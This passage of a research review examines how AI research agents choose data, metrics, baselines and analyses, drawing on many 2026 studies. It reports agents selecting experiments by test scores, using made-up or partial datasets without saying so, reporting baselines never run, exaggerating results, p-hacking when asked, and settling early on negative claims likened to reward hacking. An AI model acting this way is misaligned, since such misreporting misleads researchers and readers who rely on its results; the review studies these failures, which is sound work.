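| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

With the test scores reversed, Agent Laboratory chose the worst experiment 10% of the time, up from 1%, and The AI Scientist v2 chose it 49% of the time, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory still chose the best-validated experiment more often than any other.

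The difference between the systems may come from how they judge experiments. Agent Laboratory gives each experiment a score between 0 and 1 and keeps the one with the highest score. The AI Scientist v2 shows the judge all five experiments at once, in random order, which makes a large gap in test scores easy to see. The 200 decisions aren't fully independent, since they come from only 20 projects, but a shift this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

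The judge's use of test scores is reasonable if the only goal is to pick the best method, because they are good evidence. But the paper then presents the winning method's score as an unbiased measurement. Suppose five methods each have a true accuracy of 80% and make errors independently of one another. With 1,000 test examples, the highest of the five scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. With 10,000 examples, the number used in this experiment, it will be about half a point too high.

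The problem gets worse with more attempts. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent had to predict an AI model's performance on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent could see its prediction error for six models and keep revising its method. Over 34 versions, the error for those six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error for a seventh model, which the agent never saw, went from 3.90 to 4.00. The researchers could tell that the progress was illusory only because they had held back the seventh model. An agent that selects by test score has no held-out data left for this check.

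When validation and test scores agreed, as they normally do, The AI Scientist v2 picked the best experiment in 82% of cases. The 49% comes from reversing the scores to find out which ones influence the judge, so it doesn't mean that the system reports a bad experiment half the time. In ordinary use, the bias would matter mostly between experiments with similar validation scores, where a test score that is high by chance can determine which one the system picks.

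Luo and colleagues compare this selection to p-hacking, but their agents didn't search for significant p-values, and when they could pick the more flattering metric, they mostly didn't. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) therefore overstates their results when it cites their study and another for the claim that such systems engage in p-hacking frequently and without human direction.

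Developers could remove much of this bias by hiding the test scores from the judge, and some newer agents select on tasks they have set aside without being forced to. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) asks agents to build other agents and train them on a set of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 held back 56 tasks, checked its progress on them six times and submitted the version from step 98, although training had continued to step 111. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol held back 26 tasks and submitted update 60 of 81. This wasn't a controlled test, because nobody gave the agents conflicting validation and test scores. The choice of version probably didn't matter much either, since Claude Opus 5 submitted its last version and did about as well.

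Other 2026 agents still choose what to report based on the results. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, for example, some agents submitted only their best runs. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, little of the claimed improvement remained after Epoch AI corrected for selection that went beyond what the task's rules allowed.

### Test data and made-up data

Choosing an experiment by its test score biases only the choice between methods, because the methods themselves have never seen the test labels. Training on the test data is a different problem, since the method can memorise the answers and its score may be worthless. Luo and colleagues tested for training on test data separately.

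Luo and colleagues again used wrong labels. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, sometimes only in the validation and test sets and sometimes in the training set too. If 20% of the test labels are flipped at random, even a classifier that has learned the true rule will score only 80%. A score well above that means the classifier has seen the flipped labels or the agent has tested it on something else. Each system did 20 runs. The agents didn't know about the wrong labels, but their instructions gave 80% or 70% as the best-known score.

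Agent Laboratory beat the limit once, scoring 71% where 70% was the maximum, and the code showed that it had used only part of the data. The AI Scientist v2 beat it five times, and four of those runs scored between 97% and 100%, which was impossible on the data it had received. Luo and colleagues checked the code and found no training on test data in any of the runs. In all five, the system had used a small sample of the dataset or generated its own. Agent Laboratory also made up a dataset in one run that stayed below the limit. In total, seven of the 40 runs used only part of the dataset or a made-up one.

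Some of the resulting papers didn't mention this. A paper that presents a score on home-made data as a benchmark score makes a false claim, whatever the reason, and a reader would need the code or logs to find out. An automated checker that Luo and colleagues built did no better than chance when it had only the papers.

The reasons may be innocent. According to Agent Laboratory's logs, the made-up data was for faster training or prototyping, which is normal as long as the final experiment uses the real data. Luo and colleagues suspect that The AI Scientist v2's internal feedback rewards quick ways of getting a high score, but they didn't test this. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a paper on another research agent, came across the same behaviour by accident. It adapted The AI Scientist v2 to work on supplied datasets, but the system didn't use them. The paper attributes this to the system's original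 design, which has it collect its own data.

The test detects agents that memorise the test labels, but it could miss an agent that only tuned its method on the test set, because tuning might add just a point or two and leave the score below the limit. Many of the agents' methods scored far below the limit. In seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs, the method scored less than 54%, when guessing gets 50%.

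Kasirzadeh says in her talk that the systems peek at test data, but her paper with Luo and Shah says that neither does. The paper's tables and code inspection support its claim, unless "peeking" includes the judge's use of test scores. More recent evidence points the same way. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed an AI judge's verdicts on nine 2026 agents that had each worked on 15 open research problems, and found that the checks for test-set leakage almost never flagged a problem. Most agents failed the checks on whether their papers matched their work.

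### Is it the scaffold or the model?

Luo and colleagues tested two scaffolds with models from 2025 or earlier, and they warn against extending the results to other systems. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with 2026 models. The results matter less now if the behaviour came from the models, which have improved a lot, than if it came from the scaffolds, which people still use.

The scaffold probably explains at least part of the reliance on test scores, since it determines what the judge sees. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), which gave medical prediction tasks to four research agents, also suggests that scaffolds matter. The AI Scientist v2 checked its methods on a single held-out part of the data in 37% of its experiments, compared with 4% to 13% for the other three agents. A single split is a less reliable check because the result depends on which patients happen to end up in it. The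 AI Scientist v2 also used a single model instead of averaging several in 36% of its experiments, compared with 2% to 13% for the others.

Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists*, take the opposite view. Citing a 2026 study which found that the choice of model explains most of the variation in how AI scientists behave, they tested models without a scaffold. They gave 18 model variants multiple-choice questions about 36 invented research situations, half of them involving misconduct such as removing data that contradict a hypothesis. The average score was 75 out of 100, and fell to about 67 when the prompt added pressure from a supervisor or an institution. The ranking had little to do with size or reasoning ability, as a small Qwen model came first.

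That tests how models respond to other people's requests, and a model that answers well may still take the first metric on a list in its own research. To separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, someone would have to run several models in the same scaffold and the same model in several scaffolds, and repeat the tests of Luo and colleagues on each. This would take fairly little work with the invented task, because the dataset test needs only a research plan and the test of the judge needs only five finished experiments.

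### The baseline

None of these experiments tested how agents choose a baseline. Luo and colleagues gave the agents the best-known scores as fixed numbers for comparison, so the agents had no competing method to choose, run or tune. Yet in the surveys of papers by human researchers, weak and badly tuned baselines accounted for much of the claimed progress.

No published experiment seems to offer an agent several baselines and record which one it chooses. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) varies the baseline, but the evaluators choose it. They compare each agent's improved method with a published method they have reproduced, and with a run that only tunes settings. The second comparison shows whether the agent has achieved more than tuning would have, but not whether the agent would have included that comparison in a paper of its own.

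Agents probably have the ability to build strong baselines. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) describes a simple procedure in which language models build baselines for deep-learning methods in the sciences. It measures a baseline's strength by the share of the deep-learning method's gain over a trivial predictor that the baseline recovers. If the trivial predictor scores 50%, the deep-learning method 90% and the simple baseline 80%, the baseline recovers 30 of the 40 points and has a strength of 75%. Across the tasks in the study, the baselines recovered much of the gain. So language models can build good baselines when asked, but it is not known whether an agent does so when a good baseline would make its own method look worse.

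The string task would suit an experiment on this. The agent could receive several ready-made competing methods of known strength, with random names and in a shuffled order, and see their scores in only half of the runs. If it picked weak competitors only when it could see the scores, its choice would be self-serving. The experimenters could also count the settings it tries for each method. An agent that tries fifty for its own method and none for the competitor would be repeating the uneven tuning that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found in research on recommender systems.

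## Experiments in which agents choose their own statistical analysis

Luo and colleagues let their agents choose datasets and metrics. Other researchers have fixed the data and the question and let agents choose only the analysis, so differences in data can't explain any disagreement between agents. These experiments come from social science and biomedicine, and most copy "many-analyst" studies of people. In a well-known 2018 study, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

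The decisions resemble those in a machine-learning experiment. Choosing which survey question measures "support for the welfare state" is like choosing a metric, and choosing which countries to include is like choosing benchmarks. The analysis produces an estimate of the size of an effect, and the analyst then judges whether the data support the hypothesis.

### Same data, different answers

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with four language models, two Claude and two Qwen. The agents analyzed the referee data, an experiment on whether AI tools slow programmers down, and American election surveys. Each agent received a hypothesis and an exact definition of the quantity to estimate, such as the difference in the probability of a red card. It decided everything else, from how to clean the data to which type of statistical model to use.

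The agents often reached opposite conclusions. On the election surveys, some estimates were positive and others negative, depending on ordinary choices such as how many other factors the agent adjusted for and whether it pooled several election years. A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of every run and rejected those with invented results, an estimate of the wrong quantity or no measure of uncertainty. It passed 3,303 runs (67%), and their results still disagreed. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of that model's runs and 26% to 48% of the others'. It may have favoured its own style of work, or Sonnet 4.5 may have been the best analyst.

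Although agents can disagree with one another, the two tested in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) didn't lean towards finding an effect when given neutral instructions. The data came from another many-analyst study, in which 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, were each run 20 times. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex produced 18, while a sample of 20 human teams averaged 16. In all three groups, most estimates were too close to zero to count as an effect. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in two of its 20 runs, Codex in three, and the human teams in eight of 72 cases.

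### Choices that fixed checklists miss

To explain why analyses disagree, researchers usually list decisions and record what each analyst chose. Bertran and colleagues did this for their referee runs, using a scheme of 21 decisions. Of the 1,120 choices they extracted from 207 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 33% didn't fit the scheme.

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) used language models to read the code of 204 of these runs and 19 of the original human analyses, pick out every decision, and group the ones that answered the same question. This gave 317 decision points with 777 options in total. Seventeen of these points each came up in at least a quarter of the analyses, with serious disagreement over the choice. Of the most common decision points, 60% had no counterpart in Bertran and colleagues' list, including several that more than half of the analyses faced. One missing choice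 was whether the agent tried out analyses in code it never handed in, which an evaluator worried about selective reporting would want to know.

Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report. That figure is uncertain, since it roughly doubled in one comparison when a different model did the reading. The total of 317 is also approximate, because repeating the grouping step on identical input gave totals from 281 to 317. The common decision points were much more stable, and all 40 that more than ten analyses had reached came out the same in a second attempt. A checklist for machine learning, such as the eight decisions in the skin-mark example, probably has similar gaps.

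### Asking for a particular result

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes a language model's skill at finding the truth from its integrity, which keeps pressure from leading it away from the truth. A reliable analyst needs both. An experimenter can test for integrity by keeping the task the same and changing only the pressure. Bertran and colleagues wrote five versions of their instructions to the agent. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as probably true. The other two told the agent to look for supporting analyses, and the stronger one encouraged something close to p-hacking.

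Telling the agent that the hypothesis was true or false had only a modest effect, but telling it to find support had a large one. The share of "supported" verdicts was higher among agents under the strongest pressure to support the hypothesis than among those that expected it to be false, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 points on the programming experiment. The p-values also fell on the programming and referee data, so these agents had changed their analysis and not just their wording. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs under the strongest pressure, compared with 23% of the neutral ones. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

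Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) studied how much pressure it takes to get coding agents to p-hack in the working paper *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* They ran 640 sessions with two agents on data from four published political-science papers that had found little or no effect. The eight prompts combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure to find a significant result, which gives ten sessions for each combination of agent, paper and prompt.

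According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompting, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But whether they refused depended on how the request was framed. When they complied, they searched systematically through different analyses, and the estimates grew most where the research design left the most room for choice. So a refusal is weak evidence that an agent won't p-hack, and a design that leaves little room for choice may protect the result even if the agent is willing.

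### The estimates and the verdict

An agent can bias its analysis, or it can analyse the data fairly and bias the conclusion it states. For example, the method for mislabelled skin photographs won one of its four comparisons and lost three. An agent that ran only the comparison it expected to win would bias the analysis, and readers would not see the other three. An agent that reported all four and then wrote "our method improves classification" would bias only the stated conclusion, and readers could catch the error by checking the table. McGreivy and Hakim found human examples of biased conclusions in the papers that based their headline claim on a comparison with a weak baseline and put a stronger baseline in the appendix.

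Alizadeh and colleagues call these the design layer and the verdict layer, and measured them separately. They repeated the 20 runs per agent with an added instruction to explore defensible alternative approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy.

| What Alizadeh and colleagues measured | Neutral instructions | Asked to select supporting results |
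|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code: runs concluding "support" | 10% (2 of 20) | 90% (18 of 20) |
| Codex: estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Codex: runs concluding "support" | 15% (3 of 20) | 25% (5 of 20) |

The differences in the estimates and the change in Codex's verdicts are small enough to be chance, but the change in Claude Code's verdicts is not. How much the instruction seems to matter therefore depends on the outcome examined, from almost no effect on the estimates to a decisive one on Claude Code's verdicts.

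Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to missing rules for what counts as support. Claude Code writes a plan before running anything, and in 11 of the 20 neutral runs the plan included such a rule, for example that at least four of six survey questions must show a significant negative effect. With the added instruction, only eight of 20 plans did. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Of the 20 runs with the added instruction, 18 ended in "support" and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight with a rule ended in "support", compared with none of the 11 neutral runs with a rule. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code loosened a rule in only three runs. In some of the others, it had probably written an easier rule to begin with, since the number of plans with strict counting rules fell from six to two.

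Bertran and colleagues also warn against reading the result as deception, since the user asked for supporting results and Claude Code supplied them. They want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code because the harm comes when somebody else reads the conclusion without knowing about the request.

Balani and Panda tested only how a model interprets results, by giving it finished statistics and asking what they meant. The statistics were invented and compared two ways of prompting a language model, much like results in a machine-learning paper. There were four versions: a real effect, an apparent effect explained by response length, a solid finding of no difference, and a study of 24 cases, which is too few to settle anything. They paired each version with four instructions, which asked for a neutral reading, an honest one, a search for anything significant, or brutal criticism.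 They ran each combination 30 times, for 480 responses in total. A language model then judged whether each response had drawn the wrong conclusion.

| Data | Neutral | Honest | Seek significance | Be brutally critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Effect explained by response length | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No difference, large study | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

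The 97% and 100% combinations account for about two thirds of the errors, though Balani and Panda say they account for nearly all. Brutal criticism of the small study accounts for most of the rest. Tone changed far more often than content. Brutal criticism made the tone more negative in at least 83% of responses, whatever the data showed.

The 100% mostly reflects the model calling a small study credible evidence of no effect, which 24 cases can't show. Even when asked to look for something significant, the model mostly declined to claim an effect. Kirgis and colleagues' agents made the same mistake without that pressure, so it looks more like poor statistical judgement than a tendency to please the user. Balani and Panda don't name the model they tested, and the framing could also have swayed the judge that labelled the responses.

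### What a prior belief does

Few people will openly ask an agent for a particular answer, but many will mention what they believe. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether that is enough to influence the agent's findings, using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The study gave half the agents one belief and half the opposite one, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The four questions were whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, could see all its earlier results, and chose one of the 100 as its headline finding. With 20 agents per belief on each question, the study produced 160 reports.

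The reports followed the beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the two groups differed by 2.0 percentage points in the estimated change in welfare support for each extra point in the immigrant share of the population. Human researchers with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same data, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. A smaller gap appeared even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures at random, which removed any real relationship with welfare support.

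In the logs, the two groups' estimates were almost the same in the first round. The gap grew as the agents saw results and decided what to try next, and it grew further when they chose a headline result. For example, two agents with opposite beliefs saw nearly identical negative estimates. The one that believed immigration reduces support reported them as a consistent pattern, while the other attributed them to differences between countries and went on to adjust for those differences. Both responses are reasonable, which is why the bias is hard to spot. Similarly, an engineer who believes in a new method might accept a good result but respond to a bad one by tuning the settings further.

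Miao and colleagues then asked whether reviewers would object. An AI reviewer, running on a different company's model, passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics read 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each. A majority of the three passed 31 of the 40 (78%), although the reviewers agreed only weakly. Balaji and colleagues misattribute the 86% to Bertran and colleagues, whose auditor passed 67%. The two rates aren't comparable, because Bertran and colleagues' auditor read the whole transcript, whereas Miao and colleagues' reviewers saw a summary of the one chosen analysis, with about as much detail as a published paper would give. They could judge whether that analysis was defensible, but not whether the agent had picked it for its result.

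To measure how unusual a reported result is, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value. They collect thousands of analyses that passed review, including ones the agents tried and didn't report. For a reported result t:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share of analyses with a result ≥ t)

An m-value measures how unusual the choice of analysis was, given the data, whereas a p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, given one fixed analysis. If only 1% of the analyses gave a result as high as the reported one, that result's m-value is 0.02. On the immigration question, 4,392 analyses passed review, with results ranging from strong evidence for a negative effect to significant evidence for a positive one. The whole collection cost about $100.

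Miao and colleagues applied this to 897 analyses by 42 human teams and found that 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with an expected 5%. They take this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that people use methods the agents didn't think of, because about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent tried. Miao and colleagues also limited the agents' search to seven kinds of choice, fixed in advance, and Balaji and colleagues' findings suggest that such a list leaves a lot out.

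### Where the studies disagree

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested the effect of a stated belief, on the same immigration data, and got nearly the opposite result. They told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. Each agent's average estimate hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, and the verdicts changed by no more than chance would explain. Alizadeh and colleagues say that the belief did change the agents' methods, with Claude Code including more countries and Codex adding more adjustments. But none of the individual changes was statistically detectable, so some or all of them may be ordinary variation between runs.

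Miao and colleagues conclude that the main danger is selective search and reporting among defensible analyses. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, the bias is in the interpretation, not the estimates. The findings of Bertran and colleagues fall between these two, with small effects from belief and large effects from a request, some of them visible in the p-values.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as the agent's estimate. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the analyses an agent ran, while Miao and colleagues used the single analysis it put forward. An agent that runs 50 analyses fairly and then bases its conclusion on the most convenient one looks unbiased on the first measure and biased on the second. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because Miao and colleagues' agents had also diverged in which analyses they tried.

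Other differences in design matter too. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared a belief with no belief, which should give a smaller gap. But Bertran and colleagues also compared opposite beliefs and found little difference. They fixed the quantity to estimate, which leaves an agent less freedom, but when Miao and colleagues did the same in a follow-up, the gap remained. Alizadeh and colleagues also used newer models than the other two experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and newer models may be harder to sway.

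The most plausible explanation is the timing of the agents' choices. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents wrote a plan before analysing anything, and much of their analysis followed from it. The verdict, which always comes after the results, did change. Miao and colleagues' agents had to choose again after every round, with all the results in front of them. Their gap was close to zero in the first round, before they had seen any results. Luo and colleagues' findings also fit this explanation, since the clearest bias appeared in the choice between finished experiments. Preregistration works on the same principle, by fixing choices before the results are known.

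This is a guess that fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly. A test would be cheap, since Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 per run. It could give the same model the same belief and have it either commit to a plan or work in rounds. If the gap appeared only when the model worked in rounds, the timing would be responsible. If it appeared in both conditions, Alizadeh and colleagues' null result would probably be due to their models or their prompt.

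### From surveys to machine learning

Miao and colleagues suggest that their argument applies to AI evaluations, where a conclusion can depend on the choice of benchmark and metric, but they didn't test this. An agent that sees results before it settles on a comparison can also drift towards a flattering one without any single step being wrong. Asher and colleagues' finding about room for choice suggests that this drift could be larger in machine learning, because their agents worked with data that somebody else had collected, while a research agent can generate new data, add another benchmark or run more seeds.

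Typical instructions are also closer to requesting a result than to stating a belief. Luo and colleagues told their agents to beat the best-known scores, and many prompts for research agents do the same in some form. An agent told to "improve on the state of the art" knows which answer the user wants. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, it was this kind of pressure that changed the results, although their wording was far more extreme.

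A biased analysis is easier to expose in machine learning than in survey research. Anyone with the code and enough computing time can retrain a classifier with new seeds or test it on a dataset the agent never used, whereas nobody can rerun the immigration surveys of 1996.

None of these experiments involved a baseline either, because the agents were estimating a single effect. The agents were also testing other people's hypotheses, whereas a research agent usually tests a method that it invented and may have spent days on. No experiment on survey data can show whether this makes it judge the method more leniently.

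## Audits of agents' research projects and of agents in everyday use

In the experiments so far, researchers left one or two choices to the agent and fixed the rest. In a complete project the agent makes all of them, and a poor choice of data can spoil every comparison that follows. Several teams have audited such projects by reading the finished papers alongside the plans, code and result files. These projects are much closer to real research than a list of 20 invented datasets. But the teams did not vary the conditions or use a control group, so they can say what went wrong more confidently than why.

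### 117 papers by three agents

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 117 computer-science papers with little guidance. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with Moonshot AI's K2.5. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 topics, such as computer vision or compiler optimisation. For each paper, it chose the research question, then planned and ran the experiments. Eight of the topics needed a GPU.

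The agents also received written guidelines, which covered most of the faults that surveys have found in human papers. Agents had to include at least two baselines (one simple and one strong or recent), put equal effort into every method, report all the standard metrics, and use the test set only once. An agent that chose a poor metric, baseline or comparison was therefore usually breaking these guidelines.

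Two members of the team then examined each paper together with its code, logs and results.

| Per agent (39 papers each) | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underpowered experiments | 25.6% | 41.0% | 82.1% |
| Underpowered, GPU topics only | 33.3% | 41.7% | 91.7% |
| Departed from its own plan | 17.9% | 20.5% | 33.3% |
| Paper disagreed with the agent's own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
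| Experiments planned per project | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Hours per project | 13.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

An underpowered experiment is too small or too narrow to support the conclusion drawn from it. Zhang and colleagues flagged a paper as underpowered if, for instance, it used one small dataset or one model size where several would be expected, or a single random seed to compare methods whose scores depend on chance. They flagged about half the papers (58 of 117).

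They also flagged papers that call themselves pilot or feasibility studies, as Codex's papers often do. One Codex paper presents a benchmark with only 12 items and says so in its title. A benchmark that size is too small to show much, but it doesn't mislead anyone when the size is disclosed. Codex's 41% therefore mixes papers that claim too much with papers that attempt too little, and there are no separate figures for the two.

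The guidelines may be partly responsible. They advised agents to cut seeds, models or datasets if a plan was too big for the budget. They also told agents to use "a fixed random seed", which an agent could easily have read as permission to use only one.

Lack of computing time explains less. Kimi Code, which had the most underpowered papers, spent the least time on each project and didn't use up its budget. When Zhang and colleagues re-ran Codex on the GPU topics with eight faster GPUs, its average score from AI reviewers that could inspect the files fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. They conclude that the way the agents design experiments holds them back. That is probably right for Codex, which planned the fewest experiments, but they didn't repeat the test with the other two agents.

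### Missing baselines and old ones

In 28 of the 117 papers, the experiments departed from the agent's own plan. For example, a baseline named in the plan never appeared in the code, or the agent never ran a planned ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to see whether that part matters. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of the 28 were missing a baseline or why the agents dropped the comparisons. An agent may drop a baseline because its code crashed or because the agent expected it to win, and only the second reason would be self-serving. The guidelines told the agents to leave a note explaining each step they skipped, so those notes might help distinguish the two.

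According to Zhang and colleagues, Kimi Code sometimes reported baselines it had never run. This is worse than using a weak baseline, because the comparison looks proper to a reader. They give no count for this either, and they describe their example paper only as one whose code doesn't match its method or results. Claude Code exaggerated in smaller ways. In one paper it claimed to have used 87 benchmark programs, when its files supported only 20. In another it sometimes highlighted its own method in comparisons where that method ranked neither first nor second.

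All three agents also tended to compare their work with older baselines, even when their related-work sections discussed newer ones. This would be the closest parallel to the human papers, but Zhang and colleagues give no figure for it, and their only detailed example shows a different problem. Claude Code wrote a paper on data cleaning that closely resembles an earlier study, ShapleyPipe, but neither cited that study nor compared its results with it. An agent that misses a rival method needs to search better, but one that discusses a rival and then leaves it out of the comparison may have chosen a baseline that was easier to beat, or may have found that the rival's code was unavailable or too expensive to run.

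Zhang and colleagues have released all 117 papers with their code and logs, so other researchers could count these cases without much difficulty. They could compare the publication year of each baseline with the years of the competing methods that the same paper discusses.

The percentages depend partly on the auditors' judgement. Checking whether a number in a paper matches a results file is fairly objective, but deciding whether a topic calls for more datasets is not. The two auditors judged each paper jointly, so there is no measure of how often they would have disagreed. Király and colleagues' independent reviewers often disagreed on a similar question. The categories also overlap, since a claim in the paper that the code doesn't support could count as either a departure from the plan or fabrication.

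The differences between the agents are large enough to remain even if some judgements were wrong. But the audit can't show whether agents are worse than people, because it included no human papers. Zhang and colleagues compared the agents' papers with 200 human conference submissions, but only on scores from an AI reviewer that saw just the manuscripts.

### Two questions that experts had already studied

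Kirgis and colleagues examined far fewer projects in much more depth. Their two agents ran Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers graded the results, and they had spent months on the same questions.

In the first project, the agent had to find out whether adjusting a language model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, could control its personality. David Africa, who co-wrote the original study, gave the agent's paper 2 out of 6, a reject. In the second, the agent had to build a detector for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The detector had to raise an alarm when new data differed from the old data in a way that made the predictions less accurate, and stay silent when the difference was harmless. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original study, gave this paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject.

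Africa mostly criticizes the personality paper for what the agent chose to measure and the data it used. The five traits it studied (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) looked hand-picked to him, and its results didn't extend when it tried ten. He would have preferred an established set, such as the five broad traits that psychologists use. The agent measured a trait mainly by counting how many of the model's words came from a list of words typical of that trait. But it had also trained the model on text typical of the trait, so a model that had only picked up the vocabulary would score well. The agent used few training texts, which it had written itself or generated with a model.

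Nguyen's objections were partly about comparisons. The agent reported that its proposed detector beat two published ones, D3M and Detectron, but it compared them only on artificial changes to the data. Its detector scored 0.76 on those changes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.60 on data that had changed for real-world reasons. The agent also wrote its own version of D3M, although the original code is public, and Nguyen asked for evidence that the two versions perform equally well. As far as he could tell, the agent's detector was either identical to an existing method or part of another one.

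This part of the second paper looks like the human papers that McGreivy and Hakim reviewed. The agent's method won under conditions the agent set up, against a competitor that may have been weaker than the real one. There is no sign that the agent did this on purpose. An AI reviewer it consulted had warned it about the home-made versions.

### Errors that run against the agent's own idea

However, the main findings of both papers were negative, and the agents reached them quickly. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The detector agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than four days left. It then argued that no detector could gain an advantage from looking inside the prediction model. Nguyen called this step "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

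An inflated success is a false positive, while an underpowered experiment often produces a false negative because random variation hides the method's real benefit. Suppose the skin-mark agent's method raises accuracy from 91.4% to 93.1%, and the agent tests each method on a separate set of 200 photographs. The new method will look no better than ordinary training about a quarter of the time, and its advantage will be statistically significant only about one time in ten. With 10,000 photographs for each method, it would be significant more than 99% of the time. An agent that runs the small test, sees no significant gain and writes "this approach does not work" has wrongly rejected its own idea.

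Africa's review contains a likely example. The personality agent tried to make a model behave badly by training it on narrow data, and failed. Africa thought the small training texts were probably responsible, because this kind of bad behaviour is difficult to produce even under good conditions. The agent's choice of data may therefore have caused its negative result.

The detector paper is less clear. Nguyen wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent tested don't work. So the agent may have been right to drop its six approaches, but it was wrong to conclude that nothing else would work. Two reviews are too few to tell how many good ideas the agents dropped.

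These errors also partly helped the agents complete their task, which was to produce a paper, with no option to report that they had failed to answer the question. A sweeping negative claim let them finish a paper without a working method. Some of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result resembled reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing what the task intends. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant case under their narrower definition, which requires the agent to pass off an unsupported result as an attractive one.

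The agents also ran tests that hurt their own papers. When an AI reviewer gave the personality agent 3 out of 10, the agent ran a series of stronger experiments. One of them gave a rival technique the same training budget as the agent's own technique, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. Many human researchers in the surveys never ran a comparison like that. Before the study, seven of the 11 collaborators Kirgis and colleagues asked had predicted that the agents would p-hack or report selectively.

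The agents' AI reviewers also pointed out the central weaknesses. One described the five traits as "the friendliest possible case", and another wrote that six failed signals didn't prove there was no advantage. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they had more than half of their $3,000 budget for model usage left, enough for larger experiments. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents couldn't tell which of the many criticisms mattered most and had little sense of how much they could still do in the time left.

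A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, managed its resources differently but did about as badly when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the detector question. It used up its budget in just over two days, spending most of the money trying out hypotheses before it began to scale up the one it had chosen. However, it found and used a dataset that had changed for real-world reasons, wrote down its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result.

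### How far to trust the graders

Reviewers who have spent months on a question notice things that others would miss, such as the public code for D3M, but they also have their own view of how to answer it. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a normal review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". The agent had never seen that paper and was asked only to answer the question. Both reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work they were reviewing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some of their own group are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs.

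These biases probably affect the specific complaints less than the overall scores, because whether an agent ran a comparison is a matter of fact. But outsiders can check only the complaints about the personality paper. Kirgis and colleagues have not released the detector agent's paper or detailed logs, because the original study is not yet public, so readers have to rely on Nguyen's description of the paper.

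No human researcher received the same question with six days and the same budget, so nobody knows how a good doctoral student would have scored.

### When the planned experiment proves too hard

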